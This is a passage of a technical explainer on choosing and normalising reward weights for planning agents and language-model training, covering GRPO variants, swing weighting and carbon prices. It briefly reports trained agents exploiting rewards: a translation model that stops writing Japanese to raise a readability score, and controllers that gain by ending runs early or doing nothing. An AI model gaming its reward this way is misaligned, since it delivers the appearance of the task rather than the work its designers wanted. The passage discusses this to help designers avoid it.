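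*SINERGYM* gives power use and discomfort each a weight and a separate scaling constant. It measures power in watts, often in the thousands, and discomfort in degrees, so power would dominate without the constants. The weights add up to 1, but equal weights of 0.5 are not necessarily neutral. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* points out that the weight determines the preference only if the scaling factors are precise. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the energy used in each step to a daily rate and divides it by a reference value of 0.5 kilowatt-hours per square metre, so that energy and discomfort are both around 1 in typical operation. It then tries twelve weights between 0.02 and 2, which varies the exchange rate between energy and discomfort a hundredfold.

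The vehicle-cabin paper divides energy use by 30,000 and explains that this makes a 1 per cent improvement in comfort worth 300 watts. That explanation lets anyone who has to approve the reward judge whether 300 watts is too much for the improvement, which they could not do from 30,000 alone.

### How penalties add up over a run

An agent incurs some penalties at every step and others only once. Suppose a project earns a one-off bonus of 25 in its first year and incurs a penalty of 1 in each of 30 years. The penalties total 30, so the agent rejects the project unless discounting brings that total below 25. If someone later changes the simulator from yearly to monthly steps and leaves the penalty at 1 per step, the undiscounted total rises to 360 while the bonus stays at 25.

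The simulated town has both kinds of penalty. Its planner receives a daily penalty for restrictions and a one-off penalty of 0.02 for each stage it moves up or down, to discourage frequent changes. Dropping from stage 4 to stage 3 and going back therefore adds 0.04, but each day at stage 3 reduces the restriction penalty by about 0.035. If hospitals can cope, the reduction exceeds the switching penalty within two days. The trained planner did briefly switch back and forth between stages 3 and 4, around day 40. To limit such switching, the researchers tested it with one decision every three days, and it still performed well.

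A penalty can also depend on how long something has lasted. In the epidemic planner, the penalty for each day of full lockdown, before weighting, is 800 times the number of consecutive days so far. Sixty days without a break add up to 1,464,000, while two separate periods of thirty days add up to 744,000. The rising penalty represents the growing burden of a long lockdown, but it also creates an incentive to lift the lockdown briefly to reset the count.

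If every step has a negative reward, an agent can improve its return by ending the run early. The vehicle-cabin controller could do this by pushing the cabin into a state outside the simulator's limits. Its designers made such states permanent, with the worst possible penalty from then on, so the controller learned to avoid them.

A large enough penalty can make doing nothing the best plan. Suppose the regional planner may also build nothing, with no profit, no emissions and 10,000 households without reliable supply. With wS at 1, this option scores −10. Plan B scores higher until wE reaches 1.2, and above that building nothing beats all four plans. At wE = 5, plan C scores −86 and plan B −276. If the planner really values a tonne of carbon dioxide at more than $1,200, building nothing is the right answer under this reward. It is a mistake if the large weight came from a unit error, or if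 the designer left out a harm that inaction causes, such as households going without supply when the reward penalizes only emissions.

### Normalisation by range, spread and running statistics

Designers often have no exchange rate in mind and want only to treat two objectives as equally important. *Normalisation* rescales the components to a common range or spread before they are added, so that similar weights should have similar influence. The result depends on the data used for the rescaling.

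The simplest method uses each component's range. The worst value becomes 0, the best becomes 1, and the others are scaled proportionally between them. Among the four plans, profit ranges from $20m to $100m and emissions from 20 to 100 kilotonnes. Plan B scores 0.75 on profit and 0.375 on emissions. If these are the only two components and each has a weight of 0.5, the plan's overall score is 0.5625.

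Now add a plan E, with a profit of $90m and emissions of 260 kilotonnes.

| Plan | Profit ($m) | Emissions (kt) | Score among four plans | Score with E included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.833 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 0.5625 | 0.771 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 50 | 52 | 0.4875 | 0.621 |
| E | 90 | 260 | – | 0.4375 |

Adding E to the list changes the winner from B to A, even though nobody should choose E, which earns less and emits more than A. E widens the emissions range from 80 to 240 kilotonnes, so each kilotonne counts for a third as much. The exchange rate falls from $1,000 per tonne to $333, although both weights are still 0.5. To keep the old rate, the planner would have to change the weights to 0.25 on profit and 0.75 on emissions.

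Decision analysts have long warned that weights mean nothing without ranges. Saying that profit and emissions matter equally is incomplete without specifying the changes being compared, for example that raising profit from $20m to $100m matters as much as cutting emissions from 100 to 20 kilotonnes. Asking people to compare such swings is a standard way to elicit weights. If the planner fixes the ranges in advance, without basing them on the plans being compared, adding or removing a plan won't change how the others rank.

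Another method divides each component by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread around their average. Across the original four plans, the standard deviations are $35m for profit, 33.5 kilotonnes for emissions and 2,360 households. With equal weights, the implied prices are about $1,045 per tonne and $14,800 per household, and D wins. The price per household is nearly fifteen times what it was with the original table's units and all weights set to 1, only because the plans don't differ by many households. A component that varies little gets a high price, whether or not the harm is serious. Standard deviations are also no more stable than ranges, since adding E lowers the price per tonne to about $350.

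Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, used this method to train a language model that summarises several documents at once. They measured the standard deviations of two rewards, one for covering the right topics and one for keeping to length, on about 5 per cent of the training data, and set each weight to 1 divided by the standard deviation. They then doubled the weight on topics, so that one standard deviation of topic coverage counts as much as two of length. They chose the factor of two by testing it on development data.

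Designers who can't measure the spread beforehand may use *running statistics*, which the program updates as the agent learns. The exchange rate then drifts during training, so the agent's objective changes even though the written formula doesn't. Suppose emissions vary by 35 kilotonnes across a planner's early attempts, but by only 5 after it has learned to keep them steady. Each kilotonne then counts seven times as much as it did at the start.

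### Profit, emissions and inequality in a supply chain

Rachman and colleagues applied range normalisation to a full planning problem. Their simulator, Messiah, runs a supply chain for 100 days, and each day the agent decides how much to make at each factory and how much to send along each route. Besides profit and the inequality measure described above, the reward covers greenhouse gases from storage, manufacturing and transport. The smallest of three networks has one supplier, two factories and two markets. The largest has three suppliers, five factories, two layers of warehouses and five markets, and its agent chooses 59 quantities a day.

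The researchers trained the weighted-sum agent with PPO. To find the ranges, they trained it on each objective alone and recorded the best and worst values. An agent trained only to reduce emissions can make and ship nothing, so one end of the emissions range is probably an idle supply chain. They then spread 21 weight vectors evenly over the possible combinations and trained an agent on each with ten random seeds, for a total of 210 runs per network. After they removed any plan that another plan beat, each seed gave a set of up to 21 plans.

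They compared these sets with two alternatives. MORL/D trains several policies together, each with its own weights, and in some versions the policies share experience or adjust their weights to spread the solutions out. NSGA-II is an evolutionary algorithm that uses no weights and instead keeps a population of 300 complete schedules and recombines the best. They measured success partly by hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that a set of plans matches or beats, measured from a poor reference point.

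| | Weighted-sum PPO | MORL/D | NSGA-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | Highest in all three networks | Middle | Lowest |
| Spread of solutions | Sparse, with large gaps | Wide and dense | Bunched in a small area |
| Solutions in a set | 21 | 30 to 70 | 50 to 130 |
| Time for a set | 210 to 378 minutes | 84 to 111 minutes | 10 to 47 minutes |

In complex settings, MORL/D's hypervolume was up to 75 per cent higher than NSGA-II's, and its solutions were about eleven times denser than PPO's. Rachman and colleagues prefer MORL/D for its balance, although PPO found some plans that were better on every objective. These results are not evidence against weighted sums as such, because MORL/D also scores each policy with a weighted sum. MORL/D uses a different learning algorithm from PPO, and some of the difference in density arises because it produced more solutions than the 21 that PPO was set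 up to find.

Normalisation did not give the three objectives equal influence. Changing the weights moved PPO's plans along the trade-off between profit and emissions but hardly changed service inequality. The researchers attribute this partly to the narrow range of the inequality measure and its indirect link with the other two objectives. They also note that one normalised unit might represent 50,000 units of profit, 10,000 of emissions and 1 of inequality. Scale was also a problem for one of their measures of success, the average distance to the best known front. In the largest network, the profit figures were so much bigger that closeness on emissions and inequality barely affected this average.

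The reward had no penalty for unmet demand, so an agent could lower its emissions by producing less. PPO generally kept production low, and in the two smaller networks it lost more demand than either alternative. Two of the three objectives are at their best when the supply chain delivers nothing, although lost sales reduce profit. The printed formula multiplies the penalty for negative stock by the other components, which would make the reward zero on every day when no stock is negative. The program presumably subtracts the penalty instead, since the agents learned to make a profit.

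### Several rewards in language-model training

Some of the most detailed measurements of normalisation come from language models, which developers often train on several rewards at once, such as correctness, format and length. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the program adds up the rewards for each. A response's *advantage* is its total minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the totals. Training makes responses with a high advantage more likely.

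Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that the reward with the larger spread dominates this sum. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the advantage has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. They trained a small Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another, with a larger spread, for readability. Under GRPO the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. A judge model preferred its output to the untrained model's only 36 per cent of the time. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them raised that figure to 69 per cent.

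*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposed the same order of steps for a different reason, and added a further normalisation across the whole training batch. Suppose a model writes two responses, each of which can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the first earns nothing, GRPO gives the second an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one point or two. With separate normalisation, the advantage is 0.71 for one point and 1.41 for two.

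They compared the two methods on three kinds of task:

- **Tool calling**, where the model picks a software function and fills in its inputs. Over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 with GRPO. Correct formatting was 80.7 against 76.3 per cent.
- **Mathematics**, with a limit on length. On the AIME competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 53.1 per cent accuracy with GDPO and 50.2 with GRPO, and 0.2 per cent of its responses were too long instead of 2.1. On some other test sets GRPO was slightly more accurate.
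- **Programming**. With two rewards, GDPO passed 1 to 3 percentage points more of the tests. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors.

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, reran the tool-calling comparison and also found that GDPO did better, most clearly on format, where the smaller model scored 97 per cent with GDPO and 81 per cent without it. The benefit seems real, though modest for accuracy.

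Even after normalisation, the nominal weights had little effect on behaviour. Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, and the share of overlong AIME answers changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only at 0.25. They argue that the model learns to write short answers at almost any weight because this is much easier than writing correct ones. Changing the shape of the reward worked better. When short answers earned the length reward only if they were also correct, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Adjusting the weight also had a steadier effect with this reward.

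*RVPO* (2026) notes that weighting a pass-or-fail reward before normalisation has no effect. If an optional criterion earns 0.3 instead of 1, its standard deviation also shrinks to 0.3 of what it was, and dividing by it cancels the weight. A designer has to multiply by the weight after normalisation.

Separate normalisation still favours rewards whose scores often vary within a group. If all the responses in a group earn the same score on a reward, that reward contributes nothing for that prompt. With four responses per prompt, scores will differ within about 88 per cent of groups for a reward that half of responses earn, but within only 19 per cent for one that 5 per cent earn. Zheng and colleagues correct for this by giving larger weights to rewards that vary in fewer groups. Their model reached a format score of 0.8 in 14 or 15 training steps, against 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO, but its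 final accuracy was about the same as GDPO's. A penalty for a rare harm such as a blackout would likewise seldom affect training, because the harm would be absent from most groups.

Correlation between components can give them more influence than their stated weights suggest. Suppose a planner penalises both emissions and coal burned, normalises each penalty and gives it a weight of 0.5. If their correlation is 0.9, the influence of each on the total is close to 0.95, because the two mostly rise and fall together. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) tested a correction that removes the overlap before adding. With three and four rewards, it raised the training reward, but accuracy on new problems was slightly lower. The correction can also make a weight negative. This happened to the effective weight on format in a mathematics task where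 correctness and format were almost perfectly correlated, and training lowered the format score from 0.67 to 0.13.

Olaleye and colleagues point out that whether to correct anything depends on what the weights are meant to represent. If the weights apply to the raw quantities, as a price of $1,000 per tonne does, the program should add first and normalise afterwards, as GRPO does, and correlation is not a problem. Under GDPO that price would change from one situation to the next. With equal weights, if the plans in one group have a standard deviation of $20m in profit and 2 kilotonnes in emissions, a tonne counts for $10,000. If the standard deviation of emissions in another group is 40 kilotonnes and that of profit is the same, a tonne counts for $500.

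## Setting weights from stated trade-offs, prices and past decisions

A designer can set weights before training any agent by asking people which trade-offs they would accept, adopting a price that economists or a government have already calculated, or inferring the weights from past decisions. These methods can give very different exchange rates for the same harm, sometimes different enough to change which plan scores highest.

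### Swing weighting on the four plans

Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much one objective must gain to compensate for a lesser achievement on another. *Swing weighting* finds these amounts by asking people to compare specific improvements. For the regional planner, an analyst would proceed like this:

1. Find the worst and best level of each component among the plans. Profit runs from $20m to $100m, emissions from 100 to 20 kilotonnes, and households without reliable supply from 6,000 to 1,000.
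2. Describe an imaginary plan with the worst level of everything, and ask which component the planner would most like to move to its best level. Suppose the answer is profit. That swing gets 100 points.
3. Ask how much the other swings are worth in comparison. Suppose the planner gives 60 points to cutting emissions from 100 to 20 kilotonnes, and 40 points to reducing the households from 6,000 to 1,000.
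4. Divide by the total of 200 points. The weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for components rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
5. Turn the points into prices and ask whether the planner accepts them. The emissions swing is worth 60 per cent of an $80m profit swing, which is $48m for 80 kilotonnes, or $600 per tonne. The household swing is worth $32m for 5,000 households, or $6,400 each.

At those prices plan A scores 14.4, D scores 12.4, B scores −0.4 and C scores −30.4. A's lead is sensitive to the points the planner assigned. If the planner had given the household swing 50 points instead of 40, the price would be $8,000 per household and D would beat A by 10.8 to 8. Few people could confidently choose between 40 and 50 points for that swing, so the analyst should report both results.

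Keeney identifies twelve common mistakes that keep people from finding useful trade-offs. In this example, a planner might mistakenly overstate the price of carbon "to be on the safe side", which leaves households less protected if the cleaner plan also has the less reliable supply.

### How people respond to ranges

Swing weights should change when the ranges do. Adding Plan E from the normalisation example, which emits 260 kilotonnes, would triple the emissions range. A planner who still values a tonne at $600 should then raise the emissions swing from 60 points to 180, but may well leave it at 60.

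People make roughly this mistake in experiments. When von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the ranges in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, their subjects adjusted the weights too little, averaging 0.34 on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. The bias was smaller when the researchers estimated weights by regression than when subjects directly stated the ratio between two weights.

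Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive range were no better than weights elicited over other ranges. This counts against the defence that people might already have a sensible range in mind, and so see no reason to change their answer when an analyst adds an odd option.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared swing weights with weights from direct ratings of each component's importance and weights from trade-offs that leave people indifferent between two options. The direct ratings were insensitive to the range of values a component could take. Scores on the index of range sensitivity ran from 0.12 to 0.78, so no method produced weights that adjusted fully to the range.

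A survey that asks residents to rate "the environment" from 1 to 10 therefore reveals little about the price per tonne they would accept. Slides published by INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, list failing to use swing weights as a mistake that can lead to poor designs. Swing weighting at least includes the range in the question, and converting the answers to prices lets people object.

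### The analytic hierarchy process

The *analytic hierarchy process*, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, sets weights by comparing two components at a time. The planner rates each pair on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (one is far more important). For example, a planner might rate profit at 2 against emissions and 3 against household supply, and emissions at 2 against household supply.

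These answers don't quite agree, because 2 × 2 would make profit four times as important as household supply. With three components, the method settles the disagreement by multiplying each component's ratings, including a 1 for the comparison with itself, and taking the cube root:

- profit: ∛(1 × 2 × 3) = 1.82
- emissions: ∛(½ × 1 × 2) = 1.00
- household supply: ∛(⅓ × ½ × 1) = 0.55

Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. The method also measures how badly the answers conflict, and analysts usually ask people to reconsider if the conflict is large. Basic swing weighting can't reveal such conflicts because it asks for only one number per component.

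The method usually has people judge how much more important one component is than another without giving them amounts, so they can make the range error. Its best-known fault is *rank reversal*, in which adding an option changes the order of the others. In the original version, a plan's score on a component is its share of the total across all plans. Suppose the planner ignores households and gives profit and emissions equal weight. Plan A earns $100m of the four plans' combined $250m, so its profit score is 0.4. Because lower emissions are better, emissions shares are based on 1 divided by each plan's emissions. Plan C has the highest overall score, at 0.307, compared with 0.253 for A.

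Listing plan C twice adds no new option, but it reduces every plan's share of the total. C's emissions score falls from 0.53 to 0.35, and plan A now wins by 0.220 to 0.211. A later version of the method divides by the best plan's score instead of the total, so copies have no effect, but a new plan with the best score on some component can still change the order.

Kujawski, in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, uses the women's figure skating at the 2002 Winter Olympics to show that other widely used models can also rank the same options differently from the same information, even when nothing is uncertain. An analyst who reports only the weights leaves out the choice of model, which can also affect the ranking.

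### Turning a price into a weight

A designer who adopts an existing emissions price can skip these interviews and only has to convert the units. With profit in millions of dollars and emissions in kilotonnes, the weight is the price per tonne divided by 1,000, so $190 per tonne gives wE = 0.19. If the planner ignores households (wS = 0) and must choose one of the four plans, A scores highest at any price below $667 per tonne, B between $667 and $1,200, and C above $1,200.

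The usual candidate is the *social cost of carbon*, an estimate of the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide causes worldwide. *Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, from Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), describes one model used to estimate it. The model projects population and economic growth, derives a path of emissions from them, and calculates the resulting temperatures and sea levels. It then puts a money value on the harm and discounts later harm to a present value.

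The equivalent for risks to life is the *value of a statistical life*, which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10m to prevent one expected death. A reward that measures profit in millions of dollars would subtract 10 for each expected death. The figure applies to small risks spread over many people, and doesn't describe what anyone would accept in return for certain death. It also tends to rise with income, so a planner who used a separate figure for each district would protect richer districts first.

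Such a price can also expose odd weights. In Liu, Liu and Liu's lockdown planner, each death has a weight of 2.5 and each infection a weight of 1.0. If those weights apply to plain counts and a death is valued at $10m, the implied value of an infection is $4m, which is hard to defend for a disease that most people survive.

### Current carbon values on the planner's scale

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its latest estimates in the *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), with a central figure of $190 for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. EPA (2024) describes this as more than three times the earlier federal estimate of $51. EPA also warns that the new figure still leaves out many kinds of climate damage.

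The $190 figure no longer guides federal decisions. President Trump's Executive Order 14154 disbanded the group that maintained a common federal estimate. In May 2025 Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies that they would rarely, if ever, need to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions. Clark (2025) argues in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* that the uncertainties are too great, and that weighing doubtful dollar figures against more concrete costs would mislead the public. Chemnick (2025) reported the change in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* as a revocation of the $190 figure.

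When wE is uncertain, it is better to try a range of weights than to leave out the penalty. Leaving it out has the same effect as setting wE to zero, which is lower than any of the estimates in dispute.

EPA left out the cost of greenhouse gases when it analysed its 2026 repeal of vehicle emissions standards, and concluded that Americans would gain as much as $1 trillion over 25 years. *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), from the research institute Resources for the Future, estimates that repealing the standards for cars and other light vehicles would lose at least $700 billion through 2050. The carbon price explains only part of the gap, because the institute also rejected EPA's decision to count just the first two and a half years of a vehicle's fuel savings. Alongside the repeal, EPA withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, and several groups have challenged that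 withdrawal in court, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

Other governments still use carbon values. In Britain, the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) gives a central value of £273 per tonne for 2025, plus or minus 50 per cent. France Stratégie's *The new trajectory for the value of climate action* (2025) sets out a new official series for France, starting at €256. For 2026, Umweltbundesamt's *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2026) recommends €350 or €1,000, depending on how much the welfare of later generations should count. Canada has had interim values in force since December 2022, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Social cost of greenhouse gas emissions*.

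The January 2026 revision of *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) puts the social cost of carbon much higher, at more than $1,200 per tonne. The table shows which plan each estimate would select.

| Estimate | Value per tonne | What the value represents | Winning plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 2020 emissions | $190 | Climate damage | A |
| Britain, 2025 | £273 | Cost of meeting national targets | A |
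| France, 2025 | €256 | Cost of meeting national targets | A |
| Germany, 2026, present generations count more | €350 | Climate damage | A |
| Germany, 2026, generations count equally | €1,000 | Climate damage | B |
| Bilal and Känzig | over $1,200 | Climate damage | C |

At the German figure of €1,000, B is the best option as long as a euro is worth less than $1.20. Most of the other disagreements don't affect the choice. For example, someone who accepts EPA's old $51 and someone who accepts the top of the British range would both choose A. If household supply is also priced, at $6,400 per household, D replaces A as the best option at about $642 per tonne, and B is never the best.

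### Why the estimates differ

The choice of discount rate alone can nearly triple a carbon value. For emissions in 2020, *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* gives $120 at a discount rate of 2.5 per cent a year, $190 at 2 per cent and $340 at 1.5 per cent. The two German values come from one model and differ only in the *pure rate of time preference*, the rate at which people's welfare counts for less merely because they live later. The value for 2026 is €350 at a rate of 1 per cent a year and €1,000 at zero. The full discount rate also includes a term for economic growth, because an extra euro adds less to the welfare of richer people.

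The Institute for Policy Integrity defends a 2 per cent discount rate with evidence about interest rates and points out that federal guidance endorsed it in November 2023. Under the 2025 memorandum, agencies return to guidance from 2003. Market evidence can show how people trade present money for future money, but not whether a planner should give less weight to a person born in 2100. Umweltbundesamt therefore publishes both values and recommends testing any result calculated with one by using the other.

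Carbon values also rise over time, so a single fixed weight undercounts later emissions. The British value rises from £273 a tonne in 2025 to £398 in 2050. The French value grows until 2060 at 3.2 per cent a year (France Stratégie, 2025), which is also the official French discount rate. A planner who discounts profit at that rate therefore gives a tonne the same present value whether the region emits it this year or in 2060, so an agent gains nothing by delaying emissions.

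The British and French values measure the cost of cutting the last tonne needed to meet a national target, not the damage that emissions cause. The Regulatory Policy Committee explains that the British government prefers this approach partly because estimates of damage are uncertain. France raised its value for 2025 from €187 to €256 because the government planned a deeper cut in emissions by 2030, not because of any new discovery about the climate. A weight based on abatement costs helps a region do its share towards a target at the lowest cost, but the planner can't use it to judge whether the target is a good one.

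Estimates that do measure damage depend heavily on the *damage function*, the assumed link between warming and economic loss. Earlier studies mostly compared countries in warmer and cooler years than usual, and implied that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers output by 1 to 3 per cent. Bilal and Känzig instead used years that were unusually warm or cool for the whole planet. In data on 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, a 1°C shock to global temperature reduced world output per person by up to 14 per cent, with the largest effect after six years. Such shocks partly fade, so Bilal and Känzig estimate that a permanent rise of 1°C would reduce output by more than 20 per cent.

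Their explanation is that global temperature, especially that of the oceans, predicts droughts, extreme wind and heavy rain much better than a country's own temperature does. They calculate that four kinds of extreme event account for about half of the effect. When they used local temperatures in the same economic model, the social cost of carbon dropped to $149, so the choice of temperature measure accounts for an eightfold difference.

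The world has only one global temperature each year, so something else that happened in warm years could have caused the losses. Bilal and Känzig controlled for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and found similar effects in data going back to 1860. They also have to assume that an economy responds to lasting, expected warming much as it does to temporary, unexpected warming. The EDHEC Climate Institute calls their change of method consequential and the cost of climate damage unresolved. The study, since published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, has a 95 per cent confidence interval of $399 to $2,015. On the regional planner's scale, that interval includes prices at which A, B and C would each win.

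Estimates also differ in what they leave out. The German model covers farming, heat deaths, energy use in buildings and sea-level rise. It omits tipping points, migration, conflict and most effects on nature, and Umweltbundesamt expects that including such effects would raise the values at least tenfold. With a tenfold increase, C would score highest even at the lower German value.

The price also depends on whose losses are included. Clark told agencies to consider only domestic effects unless the law requires more. A tonne emitted in one country does most of its damage elsewhere, so leaving out foreign losses lowers the price even if everyone agrees on the damage function. Bilal and Känzig compare the cost of a tonne to the United States alone with the average cost of preventing a tonne of emissions, about $80. The domestic cost is below $80 with conventional damage estimates and above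 it with theirs.

Germany's agency instead uses *equity weighting*. When a flood destroys a house in a poor country, the loss in euros is smaller than it would be in Germany, but the suffering is at least as great. The agency therefore values damage abroad as if it had happened to people with German incomes. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a €100 loss to someone with a tenth of the average German income counts as €1,000. The inverse-income weights in the AI Economist's tax experiments follow the same idea, which the agency applies between countries.

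### Reading weights from past decisions

A past choice can imply a price that nobody stated, just as choosing plan D over plan B implied one for household supply. If the region once chose B over the other three plans and cared only about profit and emissions, its carbon price must have been between $667 and $1,200. Several past choices may imply price ranges that don't overlap.

Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, used past decisions to obtain weights for a pandemic planner. They extended the AI Economist to a simulation of COVID-19 in the United States. Agents for the 50 states and Washington, D.C. each choose among ten levels of restrictions, and a federal agent chooses how much money to pay directly to citizens. Every agent tries to maximise

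F = α × H + (1 − α) × E

where H is a health index and E an economic index. H falls with each death from COVID-19. E rises with economic output, and a given loss of output lowers it more when output is already low. Trott and colleagues rescaled both so that the loosest restrictions score 0 on health and 1 on the economy, while the strictest score 1 and 0. This makes α a swing weight. At α = 0.5, going from the most deaths to the fewest is worth as much as going from the worst economic result to the best. Two states with the same α can still put very different prices on a death, because their ranges differ.

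To find each state's α, the researchers ran the simulator for March to December 2020 with the restrictions that the state had really imposed, and again with the loosest and strictest ones. They drew a curve of the form E = (1 − H)^x through the three results and treated it as the best set of trade-offs the state could have achieved. They then looked for the α at which the state's actual result is the best point on the curve. Setting the slope of F along the curve to zero gives

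α / (1 − α) = x × E / (1 − H)

Suppose a state's result was H = 0.6 and E = 0.7. Then x is 0.39, the right-hand side is 0.68, and α is about 0.41.

The method's weakness is that it assumes each state did as well as it could. Suppose a second state sacrificed just as much of its economy (E = 0.7) but achieved only H = 0.4, perhaps because it imposed its restrictions at the wrong time. Its α would be 0.45, which makes it appear to care more about health than the first state, even though it saved fewer lives for the same economic loss. If H and E add up to less than 1, no α fits, because one of the two extremes would score higher whatever the weight.

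Trott and colleagues' own results count against the assumption. They trained agents on the inferred weights and compared the agents' policies with the real restrictions and payments in the simulator. The agents imposed stricter measures at first and relaxed them sooner, with fewer deaths and somewhat higher unemployment on average. Federal welfare was 4.7 per cent higher, and 33 of the 51 state-level agents did better by their own inferred objectives. If the real decisions had been the best available at those weights, the agents could not have improved on them over the period used to infer the weights, though the comparison ran four months longer than that period.

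Much of the improvement may come from hindsight. The researchers fitted the simulator to data from throughout 2020, so the agents trained in a world whose infection rates and job losses were already known. A governor who acted late in March 2020 may have valued lives just as highly but known far less about the virus. Governors may also have lacked the legal power to close businesses, or been facing an election. The inferred α reflects all of these influences, as well as errors in the simulator, which accounted for only 35 per cent of the variation in deaths in early 2021.

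Trott and colleagues present the inferred weights as a way to compare real and simulated decisions on the same terms, and the method is reasonable for that purpose. They write that anyone designing real measures should specify the priorities first, and they don't endorse using the trained agents for policymaking.

They also varied the weights by multiplying the ratio α/(1 − α). When the states gave health more priority, the health index rose and the economic index fell. At the inferred weight, the federal agent paid out an average of $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality. When it gave health four times as much weight relative to the economy, it paid out $4.4 trillion. The payments cushioned the states' economies, so the states imposed stricter measures. Both indices tended to rise at state level, while the cost of borrowing lowered the federal economic index. Because a fourfold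 change in one weight increased spending more than a hundredfold, an error in a weight inferred from messy decisions could greatly change the resulting policy.

### Who sets the weights

For the British and French carbon values, elected governments decide how far to cut emissions, and experts calculate the price that goes with the target. France Stratégie drew on about thirty experts from different backgrounds for the French value. The Regulatory Policy Committee says a common value prevents departments from valuing emissions differently without saying so, and lets Parliament and businesses examine the trade-offs. An engineer who adopts such a value can at least point to the people responsible for it. With a damage-based price, part of the political choice is built into the model, through the discount rate and the list of countries whose losses count.

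Neither arrangement gives the people who bear the harm a direct say. Trott and colleagues write that real use of their system would require input from representative stakeholders. *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions* (Gregory, 2002) covers decisions that involve local communities. Residents could answer the swing-weighting questions themselves, but the analyst would still have to combine their answers.

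Averaging is the obvious way to do that, but it can favor one panel and reward a panel for misstating its values. Suppose a business panel and a residents' panel agree on $300 per tonne of carbon dioxide, but the business panel values a household's supply at $2,000 a year and the residents value it at $20,000. The business panel's weights select plan A and the residents' weights select plan D. The average, $11,000, selects A. If the residents expect the analyst to average the values, they can claim a value of $25,000, which raises the average to $13,500 and selects D. The business panel can respond by claiming a value of zero, but the average falls only to $12,500, which still selects D.

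## Tuning and learning weights from behaviour

Most designers of planning agents choose weights by trial and error rather than by interviewing people or looking up prices. They guess the weights, train an agent, see what it does, raise the weight on whatever went badly, and train again. Hayes and colleagues criticise this process.

For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues asked researchers how they had chosen their rewards for self-driving cars. All eight teams that described their process had used some form of trial and error. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward this way.

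### Two rewards tuned by hand

In *ML-Based Hierarchical Prediction for Practical Energy Scheduling in Dynamic NTN-WPT Systems*, Ju and Cheng (2026) tuned a reward for three simulated satellites that beam power to twelve devices on the ground. The reward adds energy efficiency, the share of tasks completed and fairness between devices, and subtracts flat batteries, wasted energy and waiting time. They varied one weight at a time while holding the others at provisional values, picked a candidate value from each sweep, then tested the candidates together.

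The final weights include 5.635 trillion for energy efficiency and 0.48 for completed tasks. The efficiency weight is so large because efficiency in the simulator is only about 2.2 × 10⁻¹³. At that level, completing one more task in every hundred adds as much to the reward as a 0.4 per cent relative improvement in efficiency. Someone who runs a disaster-relief network, one of the uses Ju and Cheng have in mind, could judge whether that trade-off is sensible, but nobody could work it out from the weights alone. Ju and Cheng report no final weight for fairness, and their main comparisons cover only efficiency, completed tasks and waiting time.

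Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the weights for their carbon-aware data centres in preliminary experiments, to balance the components and keep learning stable. They varied the ratio of the electricity-cost weight to the carbon weight, found the expected trade-off between cost and carbon, and settled on 0.02, which they call "practically balanced". At that ratio, one unit of carbon dioxide counts as much as $50 of electricity. The unit could be a tonne or a kilogram, because the published totals are in tonnes but the simulator's grid data are in kilograms. The implied carbon price is therefore either $50 a tonne, which is close to the old federal estimate of $51, or $50,000 a tonne, which is far above any estimate in the previous section.

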